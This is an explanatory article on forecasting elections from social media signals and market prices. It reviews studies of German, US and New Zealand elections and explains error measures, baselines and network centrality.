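# Forecasting elections from social media and market prices

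## How election forecasts are made and tested

Election forecasters try to predict, before officials count the votes, who will win an election or what share of the vote each competitor will get. Since the 1930s they have relied mainly on opinion polls, but they also use averages of polls, statistical models of the economy, and betting markets. Since 2010 researchers have also tried to forecast elections from data produced for other purposes, such as posts and links on social media, mostly Twitter (renamed X in 2023), and the prices of currencies and shares. These data are cheap to collect and arrive by the minute. But polls and knowing who already holds the office each predict many elections fairly well, so a new signal is useful only if it adds information to them.

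### Polls, models and markets

A pollster questions a random sample of several hundred or a few thousand people and takes a weighted average of their answers. The weights correct known mismatches between the sample and the population. For example, if the sample has too few young people, each young respondent counts for more. Pollsters also ask questions to help them guess which respondents will vote. The margin of error that newspapers print covers only the error from random sampling, which for 800 respondents is about 3.5 percentage points either way.

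Polling errors are typically larger than the printed margin of error implies. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level US races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was 3.5 points. A printed margin of 3.5 points implies a typical error of only about 1.8, because the margin is meant to cover the error in 95 polls out of 100. The typical error was smaller in presidential races (2.5 points) than in races for senator (3.7) and governor (3.9). The factor of two describes these polls and may not hold for others. When a reader of the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) objected that small, careful surveys often beat very large ones from opt-in panels, Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the paper, agreed.

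The simplest polling average takes the mean of all polls from the last week or month. Averaging cancels errors that differ from poll to poll but not errors that all the polls share, as Stanford Engineering stresses in its account of research by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues. The researchers estimate the shared error at about 2 points per race. Polls share errors because pollsters have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and guess turnout in similar ways. More elaborate averages, such as the one in *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016), include a lean for each pollster that persists across elections and an error for each election that all pollsters share. Past elections show how large this shared error tends to be, but its direction in a new election is unknown until the votes are counted.

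Economic models don't need polls of voting intentions, though many include the president's approval rating. The forecaster uses past elections to fit an equation that predicts the governing party's vote from a few quantities, such as growth, unemployment and approval, then puts in this year's figures. The method's weakness is that it has few elections to learn from, only twenty US presidential contests from 1948 to 2024.

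In a betting market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise. If a contract trades at 62 cents, the candidate's *implied probability* of winning, the chance calculated from the market price, is 62 percent. The University of Iowa has run such a market since the 1988 presidential race. Traders also read the polls, so market prices and polling averages are never independent evidence.

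### Signals from platforms and prices

Twitter users write short posts called tweets. In this literature, a *mention* is a post that names a party or candidate. A *hashtag* is a word or phrase after a # sign that helps others find posts on the same subject. A *retweet* shares someone else's post with one's own followers. A *follow* is a subscription to another account's posts.

Researchers turn posts and follows into numbers or networks. *Mention share* is a party's mentions divided by the total mentions of all competing parties. A *follower graph* shows accounts as points and each follow as an arrow from one account to another. A *hashtag co-occurrence network* joins two hashtags if they appear in the same post more often than expected by chance. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) lists earlier attempts to forecast votes from tweet counts, mentions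 of candidates' names, network features and the sentiment of posts (whether their tone is positive or negative).

In judging whether social media mentions should track votes, the most important distinction is between *support*, the intention to vote for someone, and *attention*, being talked about. *Twitter-based analysis of the dynamics of collective attention to political parties* (2015) points out that people name a politician to praise, to complain or to make a sarcastic joke. Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, find two arguments in the literature. Some researchers read a mention as a sign of support, often after discarding the negative ones. Others accept that a mention shows only attention, but argue that attention goes together with success at the polls. Jungherr and colleagues doubt that attention and success are consistently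 linked, since scandals draw attention as well as triumphs do.

Sorting posts by tone does not always reveal their *stance*, which is whether they support or oppose a candidate. For example, a cheerful post about a candidate's downfall has a positive tone but opposes the candidate.

Even a forecaster who knew the stance of every message could misjudge support by counting messages, because one user can post the same preference a hundred times but vote only once. *Critical states in Political Trends* (2019) gives this as a reason why shares of messages need not match preferences offline. Before the German election of 2013, users often added a plus sign to a party's hashtag to show approval. In the data of Jungherr and colleagues, 1,010 users posted almost 25,000 approving hashtags for the AfD, a new party critical of the euro, in the twelve weeks before the vote. Over the same period, 714 users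 posted about 3,100 for the conservative CDU, which won seven times as many votes as the AfD.

Other methods use follows and retweets, on the assumption that people mostly follow and retweet those they agree with. *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data* (Gayo-Avello, 2013) describes a simple version by Golbeck and Hansen. An American pressure group scores each member of Congress by voting record, from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), and a Twitter user's leaning is the average score of the members they follow. Such methods classify users quite accurately, but a classified user may not vote, because they stay at home, live abroad or are too young. Hashtag networks are even less directly tied to individual voters, since the researcher has to decide which camp a cluster of hashtags belongs to and then whose votes it represents.

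Currency and share prices can reflect what traders expect from an election. If traders expect one candidate's policies to harm a country's exports, that country's currency should fall as the candidate's chances rise. A forecaster can estimate those chances from the currency's price, but only by separating the effect of the election from that of interest rates, oil prices and everything else that moved the currency that day. Share prices can be used in the same way. They can also serve as a measure of the economy, on the theory that a rising market reflects contented voters who will re-elect the government.

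Social media data is appealing partly because there is so much of it, but a large sample can still be badly wrong, as a 1936 poll by the *Literary Digest* showed. The American magazine, which had correctly called every presidential election since 1916, mailed about 10 million postcards and got nearly 2.4 million back. It printed the totals "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted", according to the article reproduced by History Matters. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 57 percent favored the Republican, Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62.5 percent of the two-party vote. George Gallup predicted the winner correctly with about 50,000 respondents, according to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*. The usual explanation for the magazine's error is that it drew its addresses from telephone books and car registrations, and so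 polled the rich. *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) reanalyzed a 1937 Gallup survey that had asked people whether they received the postcard and whether they sent it back. It attributes 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error to the mailing list and 13.7 to the difference between those who replied and those who didn't. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned the card, compared with a fifth of Roosevelt's. The split is a rough estimate, because it is based on 764 people who remembered getting a card. Whatever the exact split, more postcards would not have corrected the bias in who replied, even though the margin of error for a random sample of 2.4 million would be only about 0.06 points. Twitter's users also select themselves, first by joining and then by choosing to post about politics.

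### Measuring the error

The *vote-share error* for a party is the predicted share minus the actual share, in percentage points. Take an invented election with three parties.

| Party | Result | Forecast | Error | Result last time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | +4 | 38 |
| B | 35 | 33 | −2 | 36 |
| C | 25 | 23 | −2 | 26 |

The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, which here is (4 + 2 + 2) / 3, or 2.67 points. The *root-mean-square error* (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which here is √((16 + 4 + 4) / 3), or 2.83 points. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so a forecast with errors of +4, −4 and 0 has the same MAE of 2.67 points but a higher RMSE of 3.27. The typical poll errors that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues report are root-mean-square errors.

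Including tiny parties can lower the mean absolute error without improving the forecast of the main contest. Adding three to the example, each with a forecast of zero and a result of practically zero, halves the error to 1.33. Errors are also hard to compare between elections. Gayo-Avello gives two US races from 2010 as examples. In Kentucky's Senate election, a tweet count picked the right winner with a mean absolute error of 39.6 points, while in California a method based on sentiment picked the wrong one with an error of 6.3.

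*Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is the weakest of these tests. If three parties get 45, 43 and 12 percent of the vote, and their mention shares are 42, 46 and 12 percent, the correlation is 0.99 even though the most-mentioned party came second. The correlation is high almost entirely because the third party is much smaller than the other two, which everyone already knew. Correlation also ignores scale, so halving every mention share would leave it unchanged but make the shares useless as forecasts.

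Counting correct winners is a simple way to test a forecast, but it can make a method look better than it is. Gayo-Avello's method, run on tweets about the 2008 US presidential election, correctly pointed to an Obama victory. It also predicted that Obama would win Texas, which was badly wrong. Whether the method passed depends on whether one scores the national result or the state results.

All of these scores should be compared with a *baseline*, a simple prediction that a new method must beat. For winners, a natural baseline is that the incumbent wins. Gayo-Avello cites an estimate that incumbents have historically won re-election about nine times in ten, so a method that calls half the races correctly does far worse than this baseline. For vote shares, he proposes repeating the previous result. In the invented election, that baseline misses by 2, 1 and 1 points, a mean absolute error of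 1.33, and the error of the forecast in the table is twice as large. In the German election of 2013, the previous result missed by 3.6 points on average, leaving out the AfD, which had not existed in 2009. The polls missed by a little over one point, and the parties' shares of keyword mentions on Twitter missed by 7.4. Repeating the previous result has limits, since new parties have none and coalitions form and dissolve. The polling average is usually a more informative baseline and harder to beat.

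*Calibration* means rescaling a raw signal so that it matches known polls or past results. It can correct a signal whose bias is stable. In 1932 Claude Robinson, who studied straw polls, suggested that the *Literary Digest* correct its 1928 poll by its error in 1924. *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, by Chance, Kerr and Palmer, reports that the magazine overstated the Republican share, averaged over the states, by 4.9 points in 1924, 7.3 in 1928, 0.3 in 1932 and 17.4 in 1936. Subtracting the previous poll's error each time would have reduced the error in 1928 but increased it in 1932. In 1936 it would have removed only 0.3 of the 17.4 points.

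When a researcher calibrates a Twitter count on polls, the resulting forecast may be accurate because of the polls. The fair test is whether the combination predicts better than the polls alone.

### Forecasts before the vote and fits after it

A *forecast before the vote* is a numerical prediction published before the election, with the method fixed. An *after-the-fact fit* is a match with the result that a researcher found, or chose among several, once the result was known. The two can look identical in a paper. A researcher counting mentions has to choose dates, search words and a list of parties. Ten date ranges, three word lists and two party lists give sixty possible forecasts, and some of them will be close to any result. Even a researcher who tries only a few reasonable settings and reports the one that "worked" is choosing a fit in this way, without needing to cheat. Jungherr and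 colleagues calculated the error of the 2013 mention shares separately for each day of the campaign, and it varied noisily.

Gayo-Avello found that every study in his 2013 survey had appeared after the election it claimed to predict. He adds that researchers tend to publish successes and leave failures unpublished, so the published record would look promising even if tweets contained nothing useful. Early forecasts are also more useful than late ones, because a method that needs the final day's tweets competes with the final polls, which are the best polls.

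Predicting the polls is a different task from predicting the result, but it is useful because polls are slow and expensive. *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016) sorted Twitter users into supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and the resulting trend matched the *New York Times* polling average ten days ahead. Counting the users who mentioned each candidate matched the polls less well, which is some evidence that attention and support should be measured separately. But a signal that matched a polling average perfectly would also reproduce its errors. Clinton won the national popular vote by a smaller margin than her lead in that average, and she lost the presidency.

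## Counting mentions in Germany in 2009 and in US House races in 2010

The mention share is the simplest social media signal, and its first prominent success came in Germany's parliamentary election of September 27, 2009. Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservatives, the CDU and its Bavarian sister party the CSU, had governed for four years with their main rivals, the Social Democrats (SPD). Merkel hoped to govern with the liberal FDP instead, and after the vote she did. The Greens and the socialist party Die Linke also held seats in parliament.

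### A count that matched the result

Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, collected 104,003 tweets from August 13 to September 19, eight days before the vote. Each tweet named one of the six parties in parliament or a prominent politician from one of them. They compared only the tweets that named a party, about 70,000, with the election result.

The researchers counted the tweets that named each party, and a tweet that named three parties counted once for each. They compared each party's share of these mentions with its share of the votes cast for the six parties.

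| Party | Tweets naming it | Mention share (%) | Vote share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 30,886 | 30.1 | 29.0 |
| SPD | 27,356 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| FDP | 17,737 | 17.3 | 15.5 |
| Die Linke | 12,689 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| Greens | 8,250 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| CSU | 5,748 | 5.6 | 6.9 |

The parties rank in the same order by tweets and by votes, and the mean absolute error is 1.65 points. Six polling institutes that published polls in the same weeks had errors between 1.1 and 1.7 points, so the tweet count did about as well as the worst of them. It did much better than repeating the 2005 shares, which miss the 2009 result by about 4 points when rescaled to the same six parties. The SPD had won more than a third of the vote in 2005 and then lost heavily.

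Tumasjan's team did not think Twitter users resembled voters. The longer journal version, *Election forecasts with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010), cites a survey in which German users were 64 percent male and 31 years old on average, and two thirds had a degree. The team argues that Twitter works like a betting market, where unrepresentative traders can still arrive at an accurate price by pooling what they know. They suggest that follower numbers and retweets serve the same function as prices, because users follow and retweet the accounts they find reliable.

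The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had argued that blogs could not pool information in this way because bloggers have no financial reason to be right. Tumasjan and colleagues answer that play-money markets have predicted as well as real-money ones. That is a fair reply about motives, but their count makes little use of the mechanism they describe. It ignores follower numbers, so a tweet from an account with ten followers counts as much as one from a party leader. It treats retweets, about 19 percent of the sample, only as additional messages.

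The count also did not distinguish praise from abuse. One of the paper's sample tweets predicts that the SPD will soon dissolve, and another urges that Die Linke be kept out of government. Each tweet added one to the total of the party it mentioned. Tumasjan and colleagues were clear about this, and described the count as a measure of attention, or "buzz". They also analyzed the tweets' emotional tone. They translated the tweets into English, joined all those about each politician or party into one text, and ran software that counts words from a fixed dictionary. They did not use the results when they compared the counts with the vote.

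They also looked for likely coalitions in tweets that named two parties, dividing each pair's observed frequency by the frequency expected from chance. The CDU and CSU appeared together 1.25 times as often as expected, and Die Linke and the Greens 1.18 times. The CDU's figure was 1.23 with the SPD, its coalition partner at the time, and 1.04 with the FDP, its next partner. A forecaster using these ratios to predict the next government would have needed to know already that the CDU wanted to change partners.

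About 4 percent of users posted more than 40 percent of the messages, and accounts whose names included a party's name mostly tweeted about that party. Tumasjan and colleagues found it surprising that the heavy users had not distorted the totals, and concluded that individual biases can cancel out. They cited similar successes. In a Japanese national election, the most-mentioned candidate had won in more than 80 percent of constituencies, and a British website's count of candidate mentions had differed from the 2010 national vote shares by an average of 1.75 points. The Japanese figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of those winners already held the seat. Counts from other platforms had been less accurate. On a message board before an election in British Columbia, the party that won an absolute majority had received only 27.2 percent of the mentions.

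### The Pirate Party and the choice of dates

Whether the biases had canceled out depended on which parties the researchers counted. The Pirate Party, a new party with a large following among internet users, also stood in 2009. Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the analysis with tweets they had collected from all users who had mentioned a party or a political keyword at least once. They counted 178,825 mentions of the same six parties over the same five weeks, compared with 102,666 in the original study. The mean absolute error was 1.51 points, slightly lower than in the original.

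Adding the Pirate Party to the count raised the mean absolute error above 9 points. The party received 34.8 percent of all mentions but 2.1 percent of the vote. The CDU came second in mentions, with 18.6 percent. Taken literally, the method predicted that the Pirates would lead the next government.

People knew largely from polls that the Pirates would not enter parliament, which makes this a weak reason to leave them out of the count. Jungherr and colleagues point out that if polls are used to choose which parties to count, the tweet count is not an independent forecast and can hardly supplement the polls. A better defense is that the original paper describes the six parties it counted as those represented in parliament. Anyone could set that rule before a vote and apply it without looking at a poll. However, it leaves out every new party, and new parties are where a forecaster most needs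 help.

The dates were the other free choice. August 13 was a Thursday of no special importance in the campaign, and September 19 was a Saturday eight days before the vote. Jungherr and colleagues found no stated reason for either date, so they tried several others. They left the Pirates out of these tests so that only the dates changed.

| Dates in 2009 | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
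| August 13 to September 19 (the original dates) | 1.51 |
| August 20 to September 19 | 1.62 |
| August 27 to September 19 | 1.82 |
| September 3 to September 19 | 1.90 |
| September 10 to September 19 | 2.17 |
| September 17 to September 19 | 3.34 |
| August 13 to September 27 (election day) | 2.13 |

The original dates gave the smallest error of the seven periods, so the published figure was a favorable one, though this does not prove that Tumasjan's team searched for those dates. The error grew as the period shrank toward its last days. Adding the final eight days of the campaign also made the count less accurate, whereas polls usually improve as an election approaches. The dates mattered much less than the list of parties. An error of 2.13 points is larger than those of all six polls but not absurd, while an error above 9 points makes the forecast useless.

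Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2012) replied in the same journal with *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates*, which addressed the objections and maintained that their original conclusions were well supported. Further argument about 2009 could not settle much because both sides already knew the result, so the next German election offered a better test.

### The German election of 2013

In 2013 the Pirates stood again, and the AfD stood for the first time. Jungherr and colleagues, now including Oliver Posegga, bought tweets from the data vendor Gnip for July 1 to September 22, election day. They kept messages from users who had set Twitter's menus to German, which left about 1.39 million messages from 98,149 users. The shares of keyword mentions had an average error of 7.4 points, far worse than the polls or the previous election's result.

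The researchers' 2013 counts covered eight parties, including the AfD and the Pirates, so the error could again be blamed on the newcomers. But the published counts are detailed enough to apply the rule of counting only parties with seats. Under that rule, the six parties' shares of keyword mentions differ from their shares of the six-party vote by about 7.7 points on average. The CDU received 21 percent of these mentions and 38 percent of the votes, while the FDP received 22 percent of the mentions and 5 percent of the votes. The rule that gave an error of 1.5 to 1.65 points in 2009 therefore failed badly at the next election, even without the Pirates in the count. The periods differ, since the 2013 counts cover twelve weeks and run to election day, but the researchers' daily errors for all eight parties show no period that would have made the method accurate.

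People were talking about the FDP because it was in trouble. On September 15, a week before the national vote, the party failed to win any seats in Bavaria's state election, and commentators began to ask whether it would also drop out of the national parliament, which it did. Mentions of the party jumped on the day of the Bavarian vote and stayed high through the last week. Mentions of the CDU/CSU and the SPD jumped on September 1, the day of the televised debate between their leaders.

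Counting users instead of tweets does not solve the problem. Users who named any party named between two and three on average over the twelve weeks, so the shares of users who mentioned each party add up to far more than 100 percent. Even after rescaling to 100 percent, the shares miss the result by more than 7 points. Counting mentions of the leaders would have been even less accurate, because Merkel's share would have overstated the CDU's vote by roughly 40 points.

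Another remedy is to keep only favorable tweets. Jungherr and colleagues tried this in three ways: classifying 6,479 tweets by hand, using a statistical method that estimates the proportions of positive and negative texts, and counting approving plus-sign hashtags. All three did worse than raw mentions, with errors between 13 and 17 points. The AfD and the Pirates together received 78 percent of the approving hashtags but 7 percent of the vote. Filtering for approval removed critics and curious bystanders, so the two parties whose supporters were most active on Twitter dominated the count.

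The researchers then asked whether the mentions moved with the polls. If they did, a forecaster could use calibration to correct mention shares that were too high or too low. They compared daily mention shares with poll results on the same day and with a lag of one day in either direction, and found no consistent relationship. The same-day correlation with the polls was −0.05 for the SPD's keyword mentions and 0.03 for those of the CDU and CSU together. It reached 0.32 for the AfD's hashtag mentions, since both the party's mentions and its poll numbers were rising. The figure for the Greens was −0.29.

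These correlations are a severe test because German polls hardly moved that summer. When support is nearly constant, even a good indicator shows mostly noise from day to day. To address this, the researchers fitted a straight line to each series and compared the trends over the whole campaign. The Greens fell by about 0.05 points a day in the polls, or roughly 4.5 points over the twelve weeks, while their share of hashtag mentions rose. The SPD gained slightly in the polls while its share of keyword mentions fell. In a few cases, the trend on Twitter resembled the trend in the polls, but the same measure was wrong for another party.

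Jungherr and colleagues conclude that party mentions on Twitter follow public attention to politics. They limit the claim to a quiet campaign in a multiparty system where few people used Twitter, and allow that mentions could do better in a country where the parties that lead online also lead in votes. On that reasoning, mentions matched votes in 2009 largely because the six parties in parliament happened to receive attention roughly in proportion to their votes. A forecaster cannot tell from the tweets whether this will hold in the next election, and would need polls to find out.

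### More tweets, more votes

Mention counts are easier to test in elections to the US House of Representatives. Most races are between one Republican and one Democrat, so researchers don't have to decide which small parties to include, and hundreds of races take place on the same day. In *More Tweets, More Votes* (2013), Joseph DiGrazia, Karissa McKelvey, Johan Bollen and Fabio Rojas used these races to test whether the candidate who is mentioned more also does better.

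The working paper covered 406 competitive House races and used a random sample of 537 million tweets from August 1 to November 1, 2010, according to the abstract reprinted in *The Tweets-Votes Curve* (Gelman 2013). For each race, the researchers compared the Republican candidate's share of the mentions with the Republican's margin of victory or defeat. The published version added 2012. It covers 795 races and 542,969 tweets that mention a candidate, or about 680 per race, from a sample of about 3.6 billion.

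A mention meant the candidate's first and last name. In *Trouble convincing reviewers social media is legitimate?*, a message to a mailing list for internet researchers, the team stressed that they needed no sentiment analysis, and added that account names and hashtags did not work as well. This simplicity is attractive because a method with few settings leaves less room to adjust it to fit known results. But the team learned that full names worked better than hashtags by comparing both with results they already had, so they made a small adjustment of this kind themselves.

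Republicans with a larger share of the mentions did better, and the association remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for incumbency, the district's usual party leaning, media coverage of the race, time, and the district's racial and gender composition. Controlling for incumbency matters because incumbents are better known, and so get more tweets, and usually win. In a simple comparison of tweets and votes, the advantage of holding the seat would look like an effect of Twitter. With the controls in place, the tweets still carried some information that incumbency did not. The study's listed controls do not include polls, although a surging campaign will tend to gain in both polls and tweets.

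Rojas had also cited a figure of 404 races called correctly out of 406. According to *No, you can't predict US congressional election outcomes with tweet shares*, a commentary on the political science site Good Authority, the paper's own graph shows only a weak relationship between the share of tweets and the margin. A forecaster would probably do much better using incumbency or the district's vote in the last presidential election. The commentary's guess is that the 404 came from the full model, with incumbency and all the other controls, scored on the same races used to fit it. If so, the figure is little evidence that tweets predict results. If incumbents win nine times in ten, always picking the incumbent would be right in roughly 365 of 406 races with an incumbent running.

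Gelman noted that the same pattern weakens in races where the vote share falls between 40 and 60 percent, as one would expect if much of the association came from lopsided contests. In a safe seat, the incumbent is well known and the challenger may be nearly unknown, so the incumbent gets far more votes and far more mentions. Such races fit the pattern well, but they are easy to predict without tweets. In close races, both candidates tend to be known and attract mentions, and the vote can shift a few points either way regardless of the tweets.

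### What a baseline does

A statistically significant association can still be worthless to a forecaster. *Can Social Media Predict Election Results?* (Cameron, Barrett and Stewardson, 2013) gives an example from New Zealand's general election of November 2011. The researchers recorded how many Facebook friends each candidate for a local seat had two months, one month and one week before the vote and on election day. Of the 453 candidates, 59 percent were on Facebook. Some of these had a type of page that did not allow friends, and the researchers had election-day counts for 161 candidates.

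They fitted three models to the vote shares. One used only the number of friends. Another used only controls, namely whether the candidate was the incumbent, whether the candidate's party had won the seat in 2008, the candidate's place on the party's national list, and the party itself. The third used both. They also fitted three matching models of who would win.

| Model | Variation in vote share explained (%) | Typical error in vote share (points) | Winners called correctly (%) |
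|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends only | 13.6 | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| Incumbency, party and list place | 90.9 | 4.9 | 88.1 |
| Both | 91.2 | 4.9 | 90.5 |

Without controls, a thousand more Facebook friends went with 7.1 more points of the vote, and the relationship was highly significant. With controls, the figure fell to 1.4 points. It was still statistically significant, so a researcher could truthfully report that the finding "persists when controlling for incumbency", but adding the friend count left the typical error the same to one decimal place. The percentages of winners match 7, 37 and 38 out of 42, which suggests that the Facebook data gained the model one seat.

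The baseline relied mostly on whether the candidate's party already held the seat. Other things being equal, a candidate whose party had won there in 2008 received about 26 points more than one whose party had not. Being the sitting member had no measurable additional effect. Incumbency is therefore shorthand for several advantages, including a district that leans toward the party, a local network of activists and a familiar name. In the United States, the district's vote in the last presidential election serves the same purpose as the party's previous win.

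The researchers also tried the growth in friends during the campaign, in case the totals hid a late surge of support, but it made almost no difference. They also caution that a friend count may reflect how hard a candidate worked to collect friends. They built all three models from one election and scored them on the same candidates, so every number in the table is somewhat optimistic. The friend count added almost nothing even to this fit, so it is unlikely to add much to a forecast.

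A model of the 2010 US midterms had a similar structure. Cameron and colleagues report that Livne and colleagues analyzed more than 460,000 tweets and correctly predicted 88 percent of the winners. Without the Twitter variables, the model predicted 81 percent. The 7-point gain from adding them was larger than the gain in New Zealand, though the measures of how much each candidate tweeted were not individually significant.

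### Forecasting the next election

The harder test is to build a method on one election and use it, unchanged, to forecast another. Huberty (2013) did this for Congress in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, using an algorithm that learned which words in campaign tweets went with which results, rather than counting names.

The algorithm predicted the 2010 House races better than incumbency did in an out-of-sample test, in which a researcher fits the model to some of the races and scores it on the rest. The German studies and the New Zealand models did not attempt such a test. When Huberty used the same algorithm to forecast the 2012 races, its advantage collapsed. Methods based on the volume or sentiment of tweets also failed to forecast future elections.

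Predicting other races in the same election is easier than predicting races two years later, because races held on the same day share a national mood, issues and slogans. A model trained on some of the 2010 races can learn that complaints about a certain bill go with Republican victories, and this will hold in the other 2010 races. Two years later the bill may be forgotten, and the mood may favor the other party. Since Republicans made large gains in 2010, a model could also have picked up a general tilt toward them that was right only for that year. Incumbency avoids this problem because the advantage of holding a seat changes slowly. Huberty's result is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others. It does show that testing a method on held-out races from the same election is not enough to establish that it can forecast.

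Huberty (2015), in *Can we vote with our tweet?*, later reviewed forecasts in the United States, Germany and other democracies and concluded that every known method based on social media had failed when used to predict elections in advance. Huberty attributes the failures to basic properties of social media rather than faults in the algorithms, which would mean that better software cannot fix them. The topics users post about change between campaigns and even from week to week, as with the FDP in 2013. A method that did not use the text of posts might avoid part of this problem, since people change whom they follow less often than what they talk about.

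## Links among politicians' accounts in the US in 2010 and Sweden in 2014

Links between accounts change more slowly than the words people post, which makes them useful to a forecaster if they are related to votes. *Predicting elections from social media* (Jaidka, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) compared methods based on volume, sentiment and networks in India, Pakistan and Malaysia. Network information stayed stable when political discussion surged. But sentiment was the most accurate predictor, and social media predicted the Malaysian result poorly.

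Some researchers have looked for that connection among the politicians themselves. They reason that a politician followed by many colleagues, or by a few well-connected ones, has influence, and that influential politicians do well in elections. The best argument for this is that politicians often know which challenger has money, volunteers and a real chance, and may reveal some of this when they choose whom to follow.

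### Three measures of centrality

Measures of *centrality* describe how important a point is in a network. The simplest is *in-degree*, the number of arrows that point to an account. *Closeness* measures how few steps separate an account from the others. One version takes the number of accounts that can reach it by following arrows and divides that number by the sum of their distances to it.

*PageRank*, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives more weight to a link from an important account. Imagine a reader who starts at a random account. Eighty-five percent of the time the reader moves to one of the accounts that the current account follows, and otherwise jumps to any account at random. An account's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. For a network of N accounts,

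PageRank of an account = 0.15/N + 0.85 × the sum, over its followers, of (follower's PageRank ÷ number of accounts that follower follows).

In a network of four accounts, C and D follow A, A follows B, B follows C, and nobody follows D. The PageRank calculation starts with a score of 0.25 for each account. After one round of the formula, A has 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.4625, B and C stay at 0.25, and D falls to 0.0375. Repeating this step until the scores settle gives the PageRank column below. The last column shows the result if A follows D back.

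| Account | In-degree | Closeness | PageRank | PageRank after A follows D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.387 |
| B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.320 | 0.202 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.310 | 0.209 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.202 |

B and C have one follower each, but B ranks higher because its follower is A. Then A follows D back, perhaps only out of politeness. B loses more than a third of its score because A now divides its weight between two accounts, and B drops below C although nobody has unfollowed it. D's score rises more than fivefold, to the same level as B's. B's in-degree and closeness do not change.

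If D instead buys a follow from a fifth account that nobody follows, D's PageRank rises only from 0.038 to 0.056, and D stays behind A, B and C. Its in-degree rises from 0 to 1, as it did when A followed D. PageRank is therefore fairly resistant to fake followers but very sensitive to a courtesy follow from a well-connected account. A network limited to politicians excludes fake accounts anyway, so courtesy follows are the bigger problem there.

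### US candidates in 2010

Livne, Simmons and colleagues (2011), in *Networks and Language in the 2010 Election*, applied these measures to the US midterm elections. They found Twitter accounts for 687 candidates for the House, the Senate and state governorships, about half of all those running. In the hours before voting began, they recorded all 4,429 follows between these candidates. They also collected 460,038 tweets and 233,296 web pages that the tweets linked to.

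In 2010, Republican candidates formed a much denser network than Democrats. The average Republican had about nine followers among fellow Republican candidates, and the average Democrat had between two and three. The Republicans went on to make large gains. The density may have been a sign of the coming victory, or dense linking may just be a habit of American conservatives online. Livne and colleagues point out that their finding agrees with earlier research, including a study of political blogs around the 2004 election. Republicans did well in both years, so these two cases can't show which explanation is right.

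The researchers compared the vocabulary in each candidate's text with that of all the candidates together, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(w) is the share of word w in one text and Q(w) its share in the other, the divergence is the sum over all words of P(w) × log(P(w)/Q(w)), which is zero when the shares are identical. The researchers used a symmetric version, which gives the same value whichever text comes first. Linked web pages supplied 96 percent of the words, so the measure mostly reflects the articles that candidates shared rather than their own writing.

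The researchers then fitted logistic regressions, which estimate a candidate's chance of winning from a set of variables. To evaluate each model, they divided the candidates into ten groups, fitted the model to nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been used for testing.

In-degree alone correctly classified 74.6 percent of candidates as winners or losers, and each additional follower among the candidates was associated with about 29 percent higher odds of winning. PageRank alone classified 66.4 percent correctly, and the number of tweets 57.8 percent. The number of tweets had almost no relationship with winning, so a useless variable would probably score closer to 58 percent than 50 in these data. Incumbency (76.9 percent) and whether the candidate's party already held the seat (78.9 percent) both did better than any network measure, and neither requires Twitter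 data.

In-degree may predict results well largely because incumbents tend to have high in-degree. Sitting members of Congress work together, and their accounts are older and better known, so they probably follow each other. The combined models test whether the network improves predictions once incumbency is known.

| Variables in the model | Candidates classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Incumbency, party, whether the party held the seat | 81.5 |
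| These and closeness | 84.0 |
| These and tweet count and similarity of vocabulary | 83.8 |
| All of the above | 88.0 |

Later authors usually cite the 88.0 percent accuracy, which *The Party Is Over Here*, the team's shorter paper on the same data, also reports. The network's contribution to that figure is hard to isolate. Adding closeness to a model with only the basic facts raised accuracy by 2.5 points, or about 17 of the 687 candidates. Adding it to a model that already included the text raised accuracy by 4.2 points, or about 29 candidates. The text variables alone added 2.3 points to the basic facts, but network and text together added 6.5, more than the sum of their separate gains. Variables can reinforce each other, but small gains also vary by chance, and a single election isn't enough to tell which happened here.

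The automated procedure that chose the best model's variables left out in-degree and PageRank and kept two forms of closeness. One ignores the direction of links, so candidates can improve their score by following colleagues who never follow them back. The other measures paths leading outward from a candidate, and on its own it was no better a predictor than the tweet count. This makes it hard to treat the model as evidence that influential politicians win. If colleagues' esteem explained the model's accuracy, one would expect links pointing toward a candidate to matter most, as they did when the researchers tested the variables one at a time.

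Livne and colleagues' model judged each candidate separately, so it could predict that both opponents in a race would win, or neither. For the 63 races with data on both candidates, they instead picked the one with the higher estimated chance of winning, and got 49 right (78 percent). They note that this is about 0.88 × 0.88, the chance of being right about two candidates. That explanation doesn't quite work, because in a two-way race, being right about one candidate means being right about the other. A likelier reason is that these races were harder to predict, since both candidates had Twitter accounts, which in 2010 may have been a sign of a serious challenger. The paper gives no incumbency baseline for the 63 races, so we don't know whether the network helped in the setting most like a real forecast.

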